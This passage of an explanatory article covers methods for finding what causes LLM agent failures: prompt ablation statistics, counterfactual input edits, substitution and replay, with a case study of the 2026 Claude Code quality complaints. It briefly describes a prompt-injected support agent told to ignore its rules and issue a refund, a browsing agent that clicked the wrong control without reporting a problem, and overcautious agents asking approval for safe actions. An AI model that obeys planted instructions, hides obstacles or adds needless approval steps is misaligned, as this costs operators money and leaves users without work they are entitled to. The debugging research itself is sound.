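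Kotawala also describes the easy mistake of taking the sample size for unpaired arms, which several common calculators give, and multiplying it by (1 − *ρ*) to adjust for pairing. With three of the five tools or formulas that Kotawala tried, this gives about half the correct number. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515, but the comparison needs 1,028.

Running each call several times also helps, because it averages out sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

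Averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from which calls were chosen. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Additional runs would help less and less, and reducing the difference much further would require more questions. Miller also warns against pooling the runs, since ten runs each of 20 calls are not 200 independent results. The developer should first calculate a failure rate for each call and then compare those rates.

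### Testing many parts at once

If HOAi removes 30 clauses one at a time and none has any effect, there is still about a 79% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95³⁰, treating the tests as independent). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each *p*-value must be no higher than 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. This roughly doubles the runs needed per arm. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest *p*-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the clauses it flags, which suits a first search because the developer will test those clauses again.

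All 30 comparisons use the same original arm. If that arm happens to fail unusually often, every deletion will look helpful, so it makes sense to give it more runs than each of the others. The most efficient ratio is about the square root of the number of other arms, which here is about 5.5 times as many runs.

For a large effect, testing in two stages takes fewer runs. HOAi could run each of the 30 versions 20 times, keep the few with the lowest failure rates, and test those again with 100 new runs each. The estimate of the effect's size should come from the new runs alone, because the clause that looks most important after 20 runs is likely to look that way partly by chance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* explains that significant results from experiments that are too small tend to exaggerate the true effect and may reverse its direction.

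### Instructions that overlap or act together

Removing one part at a time can miss the cause completely if two parts have the same effect. Suppose that HOAi's tool description for endCall also suggested using it when a caller says thanks. Four arms might then give these hang-up rates (illustrative, and a different case from the worked example):

| | Tool description mentions thanks | Tool description doesn't mention thanks |
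|---|---|---|
| Clause in system prompt | 70% | 67% |
| Clause deleted | 68% | 8% |

Deleting the clause alone lowers the rate by 2 points, and editing the tool description alone lowers it by 3. A developer who tried only those two changes would clear both, although together they account for 62 points. The interaction is the effect of the clause when the tool description mentions thanks minus its effect when it doesn't:

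(70 − 68) − (67 − 8) = −57 points

Conversely, if both texts had to be present for the agent to hang up often, removing either one would lower the rate to about 8%, and each would look like the whole cause.

Real prompts often contain this kind of overlap. Anthropic used to describe some tools in both Claude Code's system prompt and the tool descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed the repetition. It also found requests in which the system prompt, skills and user messages contradicted one another, for example by telling Claude to "leave documentation as appropriate" and also not to add comments. Deleting one of two conflicting rules changes how much influence the other has.

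A developer can remove a group of related parts together, such as all the text about ending calls, and test its parts individually only if the failure rate changes. With 30 parts in five groups of six, this means testing five versions of the prompt, then six more if one group is responsible. This method catches duplicate instructions within a group. But if one rule in the group causes hang-ups and another prevents them, removing both may change nothing.

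**Factorial designs.** A full factorial design tests every combination of keeping or removing parts. Five parts give 32 combinations, and each run provides information about all five parts. With 25 runs per combination, or 800 in total, the 400 runs that include a given part can be compared with the 400 that don't. A carefully chosen half of the combinations is enough to estimate each part's effect and every interaction between two parts, as long as interactions among three or more are negligible. Thirty parts would give more than a billion combinations, so this method works only for a short list of suspects. Estimating an interaction from four combinations takes about twice as many runs per combination as estimating a difference of the same size from two.

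Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed delta debugging to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half alone. If one half still produces the failure, the algorithm keeps that half and repeats the process. If neither does, it divides the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input without each piece. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. The result is a set of parts that is enough to produce the failure, whereas ablation shows whether the failure needs a particular part.

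Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied the algorithm to the worked examples in a prompt that had models turn programming requests into logical expressions. Across six models and two temperatures, they removed an average of 65% of the characters in the examples and still got the same expressions. The remaining text was mainly identifiers and formal statements, with most of the ordinary prose removed. If a shortened version gave the right output once but failed when they repeated the check, they classed it as unresolved. One repeat is a weak check, since a version that works 80% of the time would pass twice in a row 64% of the time.

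For HOAi, each test would need a batch of runs and a threshold, such as at least 10 hang-ups in 20 runs. A prompt split into 30 parts could take nearly 1,000 such tests in the worst case, though it usually takes far fewer. The algorithm would also keep only one of two duplicate rules, so HOAi might fix that one and leave the other in the prompt. A heavily cut prompt may also fail for a new reason. An agent that no longer has instructions to help callers might hang up on them however the clause about thanks is worded.

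**Random removal.** Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets of a text and fit a simple model to the results. If *vᵢ* is 1 when part *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, and *P* is the probability that the language model gives its original response, the fitted equation is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

The weight *wᵢ* is the part's score. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the context. In one example, scoring 98 sentences took 32 shortened versions of the context, about a third of the number needed to remove each sentence in turn. When malicious instructions were planted in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

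This approach is less likely to miss duplicates. In the tool description example, the clause has an effect of 2 points when the description mentions thanks and 59 when it doesn't. Random removal averages over the two situations, much as Shapley values do, so both texts would get substantial scores. But the equation only adds effects together, so it cannot show that the texts are duplicates. A developer would need the four-arm test for that.

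ContextCite also needs the probability of a given response, which many commercial APIs don't provide. HOAi could instead run several hundred random versions of the prompt once each and fit a logistic regression to whether the agent hung up. It could also calculate the probabilities with a smaller open-weight model, one of the shortcuts tested in *AttriBoT* (2024). The smaller that model is, the less faithful its scores are to the original model.

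Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that caused a statement from text that merely supports it. A model explaining its own output can easily confuse the two. For most failures, it makes sense to remove single suspects first, then groups on the same subject, and to use methods that take more work only if those tests don't explain the failure.

### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that its work had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic published an explanation that traced the complaints to three separate changes:

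| Change | Dates in effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices |
| New line in the system prompt to limit the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality |

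Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its tests had found only slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

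The new line in the prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no regressions in the evals it ran.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evals nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, and finding it took more than a week.

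During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evals than before. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limits in its next release. It now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has continued the line-by-line ablations.

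The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it may appear. Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks or runs it used, and at a success rate of around 80%, reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take nearly 3,000 unpaired runs with each version of the prompt. Picking out one eval from a broad set also raises the chance of a false alarm. The same drop in two models is somewhat reassuring, though both were tested on the same eval. Reverting was still reasonable, because little would be lost by removing a line that saved some words, even if the finding was wrong. Anthropic also says the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an older version of the prompt might not have revealed the drop.

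Prompt ablation could explain only a small part of the complaints. The prompt's length limits were in effect for four days out of about six weeks, and the other two causes were a setting and a bug in the harness. A team that tested every line of the prompt and found nothing would still have had to check the settings and the harness.

Reading traces gave outsiders some idea of the change before Anthropic explained it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Another user blamed the length instructions and reported better results with a script meant to counter five kinds of failure. The script dealt with several possible causes at once and there was no control arm, so the improvement doesn't show that the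 length instructions were responsible, although InfoQ says it validates Anthropic's diagnosis.

### Making prompts shorter

Ablation can also show which instructions a prompt no longer needs. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI advises developers to start with a working prompt and tools, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evals after each removal. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check the effect on their own tasks. It also warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe actions it should simply carry out. Deleting only one copy may have no visible effect, which is a good reason to remove instructions in groups.

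For voice agents, OpenAI recommends working in the other direction, starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only for behaviours that fail in testing. This gives a team a reason for every rule in the prompt. The approach is harder with an agent that already takes calls, since a minimal prompt could bring back failures that old rules were preventing.

Anthropic made a much larger cut in the summer of 2026, removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evals. The cuts included examples, repeated tool instructions and strict prohibitions. For instance, Anthropic replaced detailed limits on code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

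Those evals may have missed a small loss, as Anthropic's usual evals had missed the effect of the length limits in April. When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the output, Cat Wu of Anthropic replied, "We don't have complete confidence" (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Wu said the team was still building evals for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Coding evals might not detect a change in such behaviour. Removing most of a prompt at once also doesn't show what each line did, and some useful rules may have been removed along with harmful ones.

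The shorter prompt is only for Anthropic's most advanced models, and older ones still get the full version. An ablation result therefore applies to the model the developer tested. If HOAi moved its agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, it would have to rerun the four arms, because the new model might handle the clause about thanks correctly or struggle with a rule that never caused problems before.

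## Changing the input or an intermediate result to test a suspected cause

Removing a clause from HOAi's prompt can show whether the agent needs that clause to hang up, but not what in the call triggers the hang-up. GPT-5.4 attributed it to the caller saying "Thank you". Another possibility is that the agent treats a completed address look-up as a completed call, and would have said goodbye whatever the caller said next. A developer can distinguish between these explanations by keeping the prompt the same and changing the call.

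The changed call is a counterfactual input, which differs from the failing input only in the suspected cause. The two inputs form a minimal pair. Karvonen and colleagues made a minimal pair by renaming a function's max and min parameters to a and b.

### Writing the prediction first

1. State the suspected cause as something in the input, for example "the agent hangs up because the caller's last message is a thank-you".
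2. Write down what each competing explanation predicts for the edited input.
3. Edit the frozen request and compare it with the original line by line.
4. Run both versions in batches, as in an ablation.

Step 2 has to come before step 4 because a developer can make almost any result fit a theory afterwards. If the agent still hangs up when the caller says "Okay", one who favors the thank-you theory can say that "Okay" is also a way of signing off. That may be true, but a developer who believes it should choose a different word before the test.

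Two papers from 2020 set out most of the method, when researchers mainly tested small classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests a language model using only its inputs and outputs. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the prediction of Google's sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, yet Google's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs labelled answers, because each compares two outputs of the same model. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models.

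In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. A contrast set is a group of such edited versions of one original item. For example, one item pairs a photograph with the caption "Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face". Changing "Two" to "Three" makes the caption false, so a model that understands the task should change its answer too. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

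Both papers start from what a model should do, but finding a cause also requires predicting what the faulty model will do under each explanation. The most useful edits are those for which these predictions differ. For example, replacing the caller's "Thank you" with "Okay" is an invariance test by CheckList's standard, because a good agent would stay on the line either way. If thanks cause the hang-ups, this edit should reduce the failure rate, but if the completed look-up causes them, the rate should stay the same.

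### Four edits to the voice-agent call

The table gives the predictions for four edits to HOAi's call, with illustrative results.

| Edit to the call | Prediction if thanks cause the hang-ups | Prediction if the completed look-up causes them | Hang-ups in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70 |
| "Thank you" becomes "Okay" | Falls | Stays near 70 | 9 |
| "Thank you" becomes "Thank you. When is the pool open?" | Stays high if the word alone is enough | Stays high if the caller's words make no difference | 2 |
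| The caller says thank you when giving the address, and later just "Okay" | Stays high if thanks count anywhere in the call | Stays near 70 | 11 |
| The agent asks for a name instead of an address, so there is no look-up, and the caller still says "Thank you" | Stays near 70 | Falls | 30 |

The drop from 70 to 9 with "Okay" supports GPT-5.4's stated reason. It also shows that a completed look-up alone doesn't make the agent hang up often. If the rate had stayed at 70, that would have been evidence against the stated reason, however well it matched the wording of the prompt.

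Adding a question is a weaker test of the two explanations, since almost any agent would answer a direct question. But it does test Lai's view that the model reacted to "thanks" and ignored the rest of the condition. An agent that did so would hang up on the caller who asks about the pool. This agent hung up only 2 times in 100, so it evidently does take account of whether the caller has more to say. It wrongly treats a bare thank-you as a sign that there are no more questions, so HOAi could try defining "no more questions" more clearly instead of adding a ban.

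Moving the thanks earlier gives about the same rate as "Okay" alone, so an earlier thank-you has little or no effect. If the rate had stayed near 70, the agent would have been reacting to thanks anywhere in the conversation, and HOAi could have seen the problem with any caller who said thanks.

Removing the look-up lowers the rate from 70 to 30 even though the caller still says thank you. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The agent hangs up most often when thanks follow a completed look-up, perhaps because the caller appears to be thanking it for a finished job. GPT-5.4's account would then be correct but incomplete, and a developer who tried only "Okay" would have confirmed it and missed the second cause.

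Adding the question about the pool can also test whether a speech recognition error caused the failure. If the recording shows that the caller asked about the pool and speech-to-text omitted the question, the edited message is the correct transcript, and the drop to 2 shows that an accurate transcript would probably have prevented the failure.

### Supplying a correct intermediate result

Typing in the correct transcript is an example of substitution, in which the developer replaces the output of one stage with a correct version and lets the later stages run as usual. If the final answer is then correct, the fault was in that stage or an earlier one, and if it is still wrong, a later stage is also at fault. The substitute can be a document, a tool result or an entry in the agent's memory.

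When a step's output is worse than what a person would have produced, a tester can substitute the person's version. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* describes workflows in which every step looks good but the whole does worse than a person would, possibly because the steps are too rigid. Replacing any single step's output won't fix such a workflow.

Suppose HOAi's agent answers questions about association rules by searching a collection of documents. The team takes 200 questions with known answers (an illustrative number) and checks, for each one, whether the search found the document containing the rule.

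| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct document retrieved | 130 | 20 (apparent generation failures) |
| Correct document not retrieved | 10 | 40 (apparent retrieval failures) |

The table suggests that better search would fix 40 of the 60 wrong answers. To test this, the team puts the correct document into those 40 requests, and 28 of the answers come out right. When the team re-runs the same 40 requests unchanged, 4 come out right through sampling alone. The document therefore accounts for about 24 of the 28 correct answers. In the other 12 cases, the model answers wrongly even with the document in the request.

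For the 20 apparent generation failures, the team can remove every document except the correct one. If an answer is then correct, the other documents caused the error, so the failure is partly a search problem. The 10 answers that were right without the correct document are also worth checking. If the model still gets them right with no documents at all, it is probably relying on what associations usually do, and will give wrong answers about an association with an unusual rule.

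**Sorting failures without substitution.** *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a table of this kind to six agents that answered 830 difficult questions with the same search tool. For five of the agents, 52% to 64% of errors were retrieval failures. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had found a document with the answer in 52% of its errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within a point of Kimi in accuracy, but most of its errors were retrieval failures, so the two may need different fixes.

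The split also depends on whether unanswered questions count as failures. Kimi gave no answer to 16.5% of the questions, and leaving these out cuts retrieval failures from 48% of its errors to 24%. "Retrieval" is also a broad label, since it can cover how the application splits up documents, words the search and ranks the results. According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), earlier lists of errors came from very simple systems and missed whole classes of error in the steps before generation.

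These labels sometimes predict the effect of a fix quite well. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) used a judge model to label failures in nine memory set-ups. Retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of questions, and failures to use what the system had retrieved affected 4% to 8%. In the simplest set-up, replacing keyword search with a better method reduced retrieval failures from 35% to 11% of questions and raised accuracy from 59% to 81%, which is close to the gain the labels implied.

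### What substitution found in memory systems

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) uses substitution to study cases in which an agent could recall a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it. For instance, a user asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and in a later session the agent recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The agent used GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and looks them up later.

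For each of 722 such failures, the researchers first added the original piece of conversation to the request. If the agent then took the preference into account, they classed the case as a retrieval failure. If it didn't, they supplied the preference as a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They classed the case as a comprehension failure if the agent then took the preference into account, and as an application failure if it still didn't.

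| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Supplying the right conversation fixed fewer than a third of the failures, so even a perfect search would have left most of them. This result seems to be the opposite of Yuan and colleagues' because the two studies selected different failures. Yuan and colleagues asked direct questions and counted every wrong answer. Feng and colleagues gave the agent tasks that didn't mention the preference, and kept only cases in which the agent had already passed a recall test.

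The 53% for comprehension is probably too high. With a one-line statement about an allergy, the model doesn't have to work out the preference, but the statement also signals that the allergy matters to this task, which may explain some of the recoveries. The 53% also includes any cases that would have passed on a second try without the added statement, though there should be few of these because GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0.

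Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, also tested whether the memory system had stored the information properly. They measured accuracy under three conditions, on the same questions:

- *A*₁ is the accuracy of the system as it normally runs.
- *A*₂ is the accuracy when the search returns the relevant items from the system's own memory.
- *A*₃ is the accuracy when the model receives the relevant passages of the original conversations.

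The differences divide the errors among the stages:

retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁

writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂

error in use = 1 − *A*₃

They add up to 1 − *A*₁, the total error rate. One system serves as a check on the method because it stores conversations word for word. It loses nothing when writing, so its writing error should be zero. The researchers say the results point to a stage worth repairing, but they don't claim to divide the causes exactly.

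In one case, a user has a budget app called PennyTrack that works with ZephyrBank. The user also mentions that Alex has a finance app, CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When later asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given the right stored items. The other three did so only when given the original conversation, because their memories had lost the link between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank. Mem0, for example, had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

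A model reading the six answers could not have told these cases apart, and the two-by-two table would have misclassified some of them. The system that stores everything word for word had retrieved the sentence about ZephyrBank, so the table would classify its error as a generation failure. But the search had missed the lines showing that CoinWatch belonged to Alex, and the system answered correctly once those lines were included. Retrieving the sentence that contains the answer isn't always enough, because the model may need another sentence to interpret it.

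Substitution takes more computation when the suspected fault is early in a long pipeline, because every later stage has to run again. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) again defines a decisive fault by assuming a correction, but the researchers don't carry it out, partly because of the computation required and partly because a later stage could fail in the re-run for an unrelated reason. Their benchmark relies on human annotators instead.

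### How these tests go wrong

**The edit changes more than one thing.** Asking the caller for a name instead of an address removes the look-up from HOAi's call, but it also leaves the agent without an address. If the system prompt tells the agent to get one, this new reason to stay on the line could explain the drop from 70 hang-ups to 30. HOAi can check this by adding an arm in which the system prompt already contains the address, as it might for a recognised phone number. If that arm also gives about 30 hang-ups, the look-up matters, but if it gives about 70, the missing address caused the drop.

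Published substitutions can have the same problem. In *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, models given every stored entry averaged 14.8% accuracy, while a comparison system given the correct graph of how the facts depend on one another reached 54.2%. The models already had every entry, so the improvement can't come from finding missing ones. Even with the graph, accuracy was only 41.2% and 33.3% on two types of task, which suggests that the reasoning was hard.

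Contrast sets can also change too much at once to isolate a cause. In one example, Gardner and colleagues make a negative film review positive by rewriting its comments on the premise, the jokes and the audience's reaction. This edit works for measuring whether a model recognises a positive review, but it can't show which comment the model was responding to.

**The edited input is unnatural.** A caller might plausibly answer "What can I help you with today?" with "Okay", but not with "Gratitude is absent", and the agent may react to the strangeness of such a reply. The simplest way to avoid this is to take replacement wording from real calls. The team can also mix edited transcripts with real ones and ask a colleague to pick out the edited ones.

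The test should also include an edit that ought to make no difference, such as a new street number used consistently throughout the call. Such edits sometimes change outputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped people's names in tweets, the predictions of five sentiment models changed in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases. If a new street number changes HOAi's hang-up rate by 15 points, a 15-point change after editing the thank-you is weak evidence that the thank-you causes the hang-ups.

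Replacing search results with only relevant documents can make a test unrealistically easy. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mem0 after 50 sessions, the model failed to use the relevant passages correctly in about 2% of cases when given only those passages, but in 20% when they were mixed with the other items Mem0 had retrieved. A developer who replaces all the search results with one perfect document will therefore underestimate how often the model makes mistakes in production. Adding the correct document to the existing results is a fairer test of what better search would achieve.

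**Variants written by a model can reveal what the agent should infer.** Models can produce dozens of variants quickly, but the wording of the request affects what they write. If HOAi asks for calls in which "the caller says thank you but hasn't finished", a model may write "Thank you, but I still have a question". The agent will stay on the line because the caller has said they aren't finished, so the test won't show how it handles a bare thank-you.

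Giving the writing model a narrow instruction, such as "replace the last message with another short acknowledgement", is safer than explaining the theory to it. Someone should then read the variants for giveaway phrases. A simple classifier that sees only the words can help. Xu and Gao used one to show that the wording alone gave away planted errors. For substitution, Zhu and colleagues avoid a similar leak by supplying the right answer alongside competing ones without indicating which is right.

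Model-written tests also contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues built their test questions with a model's help and repaired them, but an audit by another model still flagged 3.7% for problems such as ambiguity, weak evidence or a wrong answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits that change the right answer and leave the easier ones to automation. They also advise against watching a model's outputs while writing, because this biases the edits towards that model's quirks. The same advice applies to edits that the failing model proposes for itself, which Mayne and colleagues found are often far too large or too small.

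Running "Thank you" and "Okay" 100 times each gives a precise result for one call and two expressions. It doesn't show that the agent treats "Thanks", "Cheers" and "That's great" the same way, or that other calls behave like this one. To test this, HOAi could write a CheckList template with one slot for the acknowledgement and another for the agent's preceding question, fill in several options for each, and run every combination in calls from different callers. It should then compare the failure rates call by call.

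Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove there is none, since nobody can write every possible edit. If none of HOAi's edits changes the hang-up rate, the cause may be something nobody thought to vary. If "Okay" lowers the rate in most calls but not when the caller sounds annoyed, those calls are worth reading before anyone changes the prompt.

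## Re-running an agent from a chosen step

HOAi's hang-up came from a single model call, so Lai could study it by freezing one request. Other agents take dozens of steps before anyone notices a problem, and they often decide on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where they carry it out. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier.

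The two steps can be much further apart. *AgenTracer* describes a run in which agents were asked which region had the highest infant formula sales in a company's early 2024 figures, and wrongly answered "North". One model that read the log attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The actual mistake was at step 2, where an agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

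A developer can test a claim like this by replay, continuing the recorded run from the suspected step with a different action.

### The procedure

1. Choose the suspected step and write down what the agent should have done there.
2. Restore everything the agent had at that point, including its messages, its settings and the state of any files and databases.
3. Replace that one action and let the same agent continue to the end.
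4. Repeat this several times. Also continue the same number of times from the same point with the original action left in place.
5. Compare the shares of continuations that succeed.

Suppose a caller tells HOAi's agent, "I'm at 40 Elm Court and the gate is broken. Who pays for it?" At step 1 the agent looks up 14 Elm Court. At step 2 it opens the rules of the association it finds there, at step 3 it searches them for "gate", and at step 4 it wrongly tells the caller that the homeowner pays. One developer suspects the address and another suspects the search. Replay might give these results (illustrative numbers):

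| Continue from | Action at that step | Right answers in 20 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Original: look up 14 Elm Court | 2 |
| Step 1 | Corrected: look up 40 Elm Court | 17 |
| Step 3 | Original: search for "gate" | 1 |
| Step 3 | Changed: search for "gates, fences and repairs" | 2 |

Correcting the address raises the success rate by 75 percentage points, while changing the search raises it by 5 points, which is just one more successful run. The address is therefore the better explanation for the failure.

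Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the arm with the original action a paired placebo. Their benchmark scores a proposed correction by its "causal repair". If *a* is the original action, *a′* is the replacement and each arm has *k* continuations, this is

(successes after *a′* − successes after *a*) / *k*

The subtraction removes any success the agent would have had anyway, which can be considerable. Canale and Soulis collected 78 failed runs of agents working in a simulated retail back office, including a run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They continued each run five times from a point shortly before its first irreversible action, without changing anything. In 16 of the 78 runs, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five continuations, so almost any edit to those runs could have appeared to fix them.

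*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) also cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed by chance. *VERSE* (2026), which replays coding agents' work, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. This takes less compute than a placebo arm, but with only one repeat, many chance successes still count as repairs.

The same model also has to continue the run after the correction, at its production settings. A stronger model may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Repairs for Whom?* measures how much a team loses when it chooses a repair by testing it on a different agent from the one that has to carry it out.

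### What DoVer found

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned to replay after examining the labels in Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. They reviewed 29 runs on tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and judged the labelled step uncertain in 14 of them, for three overlapping reasons:

- In 9 runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
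- In 5 runs, the fault lay between two agents. In a similar case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In 7 runs, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The researchers found the problem while comparing models' answers with the labels, so they may have doubted some labels partly because the models disagreed, which would exaggerate the gap.

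Their system, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), treats a model's diagnosis as a guess to test. It has four stages:

1. A model splits the log into trials. A trial is one plan and the steps that carry it out, so a new trial begins whenever the agents make a new plan.
2. For each trial, a model names a suspected step and agent, and gives a reason.
3. A model turns this suspicion into an edit, either to the coordinating agent's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent.
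4. The system restores the run at the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

The results of the three runs decide the verdict on the diagnosis:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three runs complete the task |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two complete it, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get about one milestone further than before |
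| Refuted | Fewer than two complete it, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting that much further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, typically because the agents did not carry out the edit |

The milestones, at most five per task, come from a human solution. GPT-5 judged which ones a run had reached and whether the agents had followed the edit.

Ma and colleagues had to produce new failures because the published logs don't contain enough information to restore a run. They used Magentic-One, a framework in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, for three of their datasets. They used another framework, AG2, for GSMPlus, a set of maths problems.

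| Dataset | Edited trials | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

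In one refuted case, the agents had to find out when the Tri-Rail train with the most passengers on May 27, 2019, was due in Pompano Beach. The diagnosing model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened that file. The edit was an instruction to open the file. The agent opened it again, and the run still failed.

This diagnosis was plainly wrong, but a verdict can also be refuted when the model blamed the right step. The re-run will still fail if the correction is bad or if the agents make another serious mistake later.

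Most verdicts on the harder tasks were inconclusive, but these runs were still useful. In one, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After reviewing the inconclusive runs, Ma and colleagues added a scroll-to-bottom tool and fixed how the agent handled PDFs. DoVer's edits could then repair this run and two others.

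The validated verdicts are harder to trust, because the rule has no placebo arm. If the agents would succeed on an unedited retry with probability *p*, at least two of three runs succeed with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This is about 10% when *p* is 20%, and 22% when *p* is 30%. DoVer validated around 16% of its diagnoses on the two Who&When datasets, so luck could explain much of that. The GSMPlus result is even more doubtful. The agents had solved 91% of those problems on the first attempt, so they would probably have solved many of the others on a second.

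Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticises the final answer and then revises it or has the agents continue for another round. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This supports their view that a correction works better at the point of failure than at the end, but DoVer had an advantage in the comparison because it made about four edits per run and tried each three times.

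### Corrections written by a model that knows the answer

AgenTracer uses replay to produce training labels. An analysing model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. It writes a small correction for the first step, and the system re-runs the agents from there. If they still fail, the model moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

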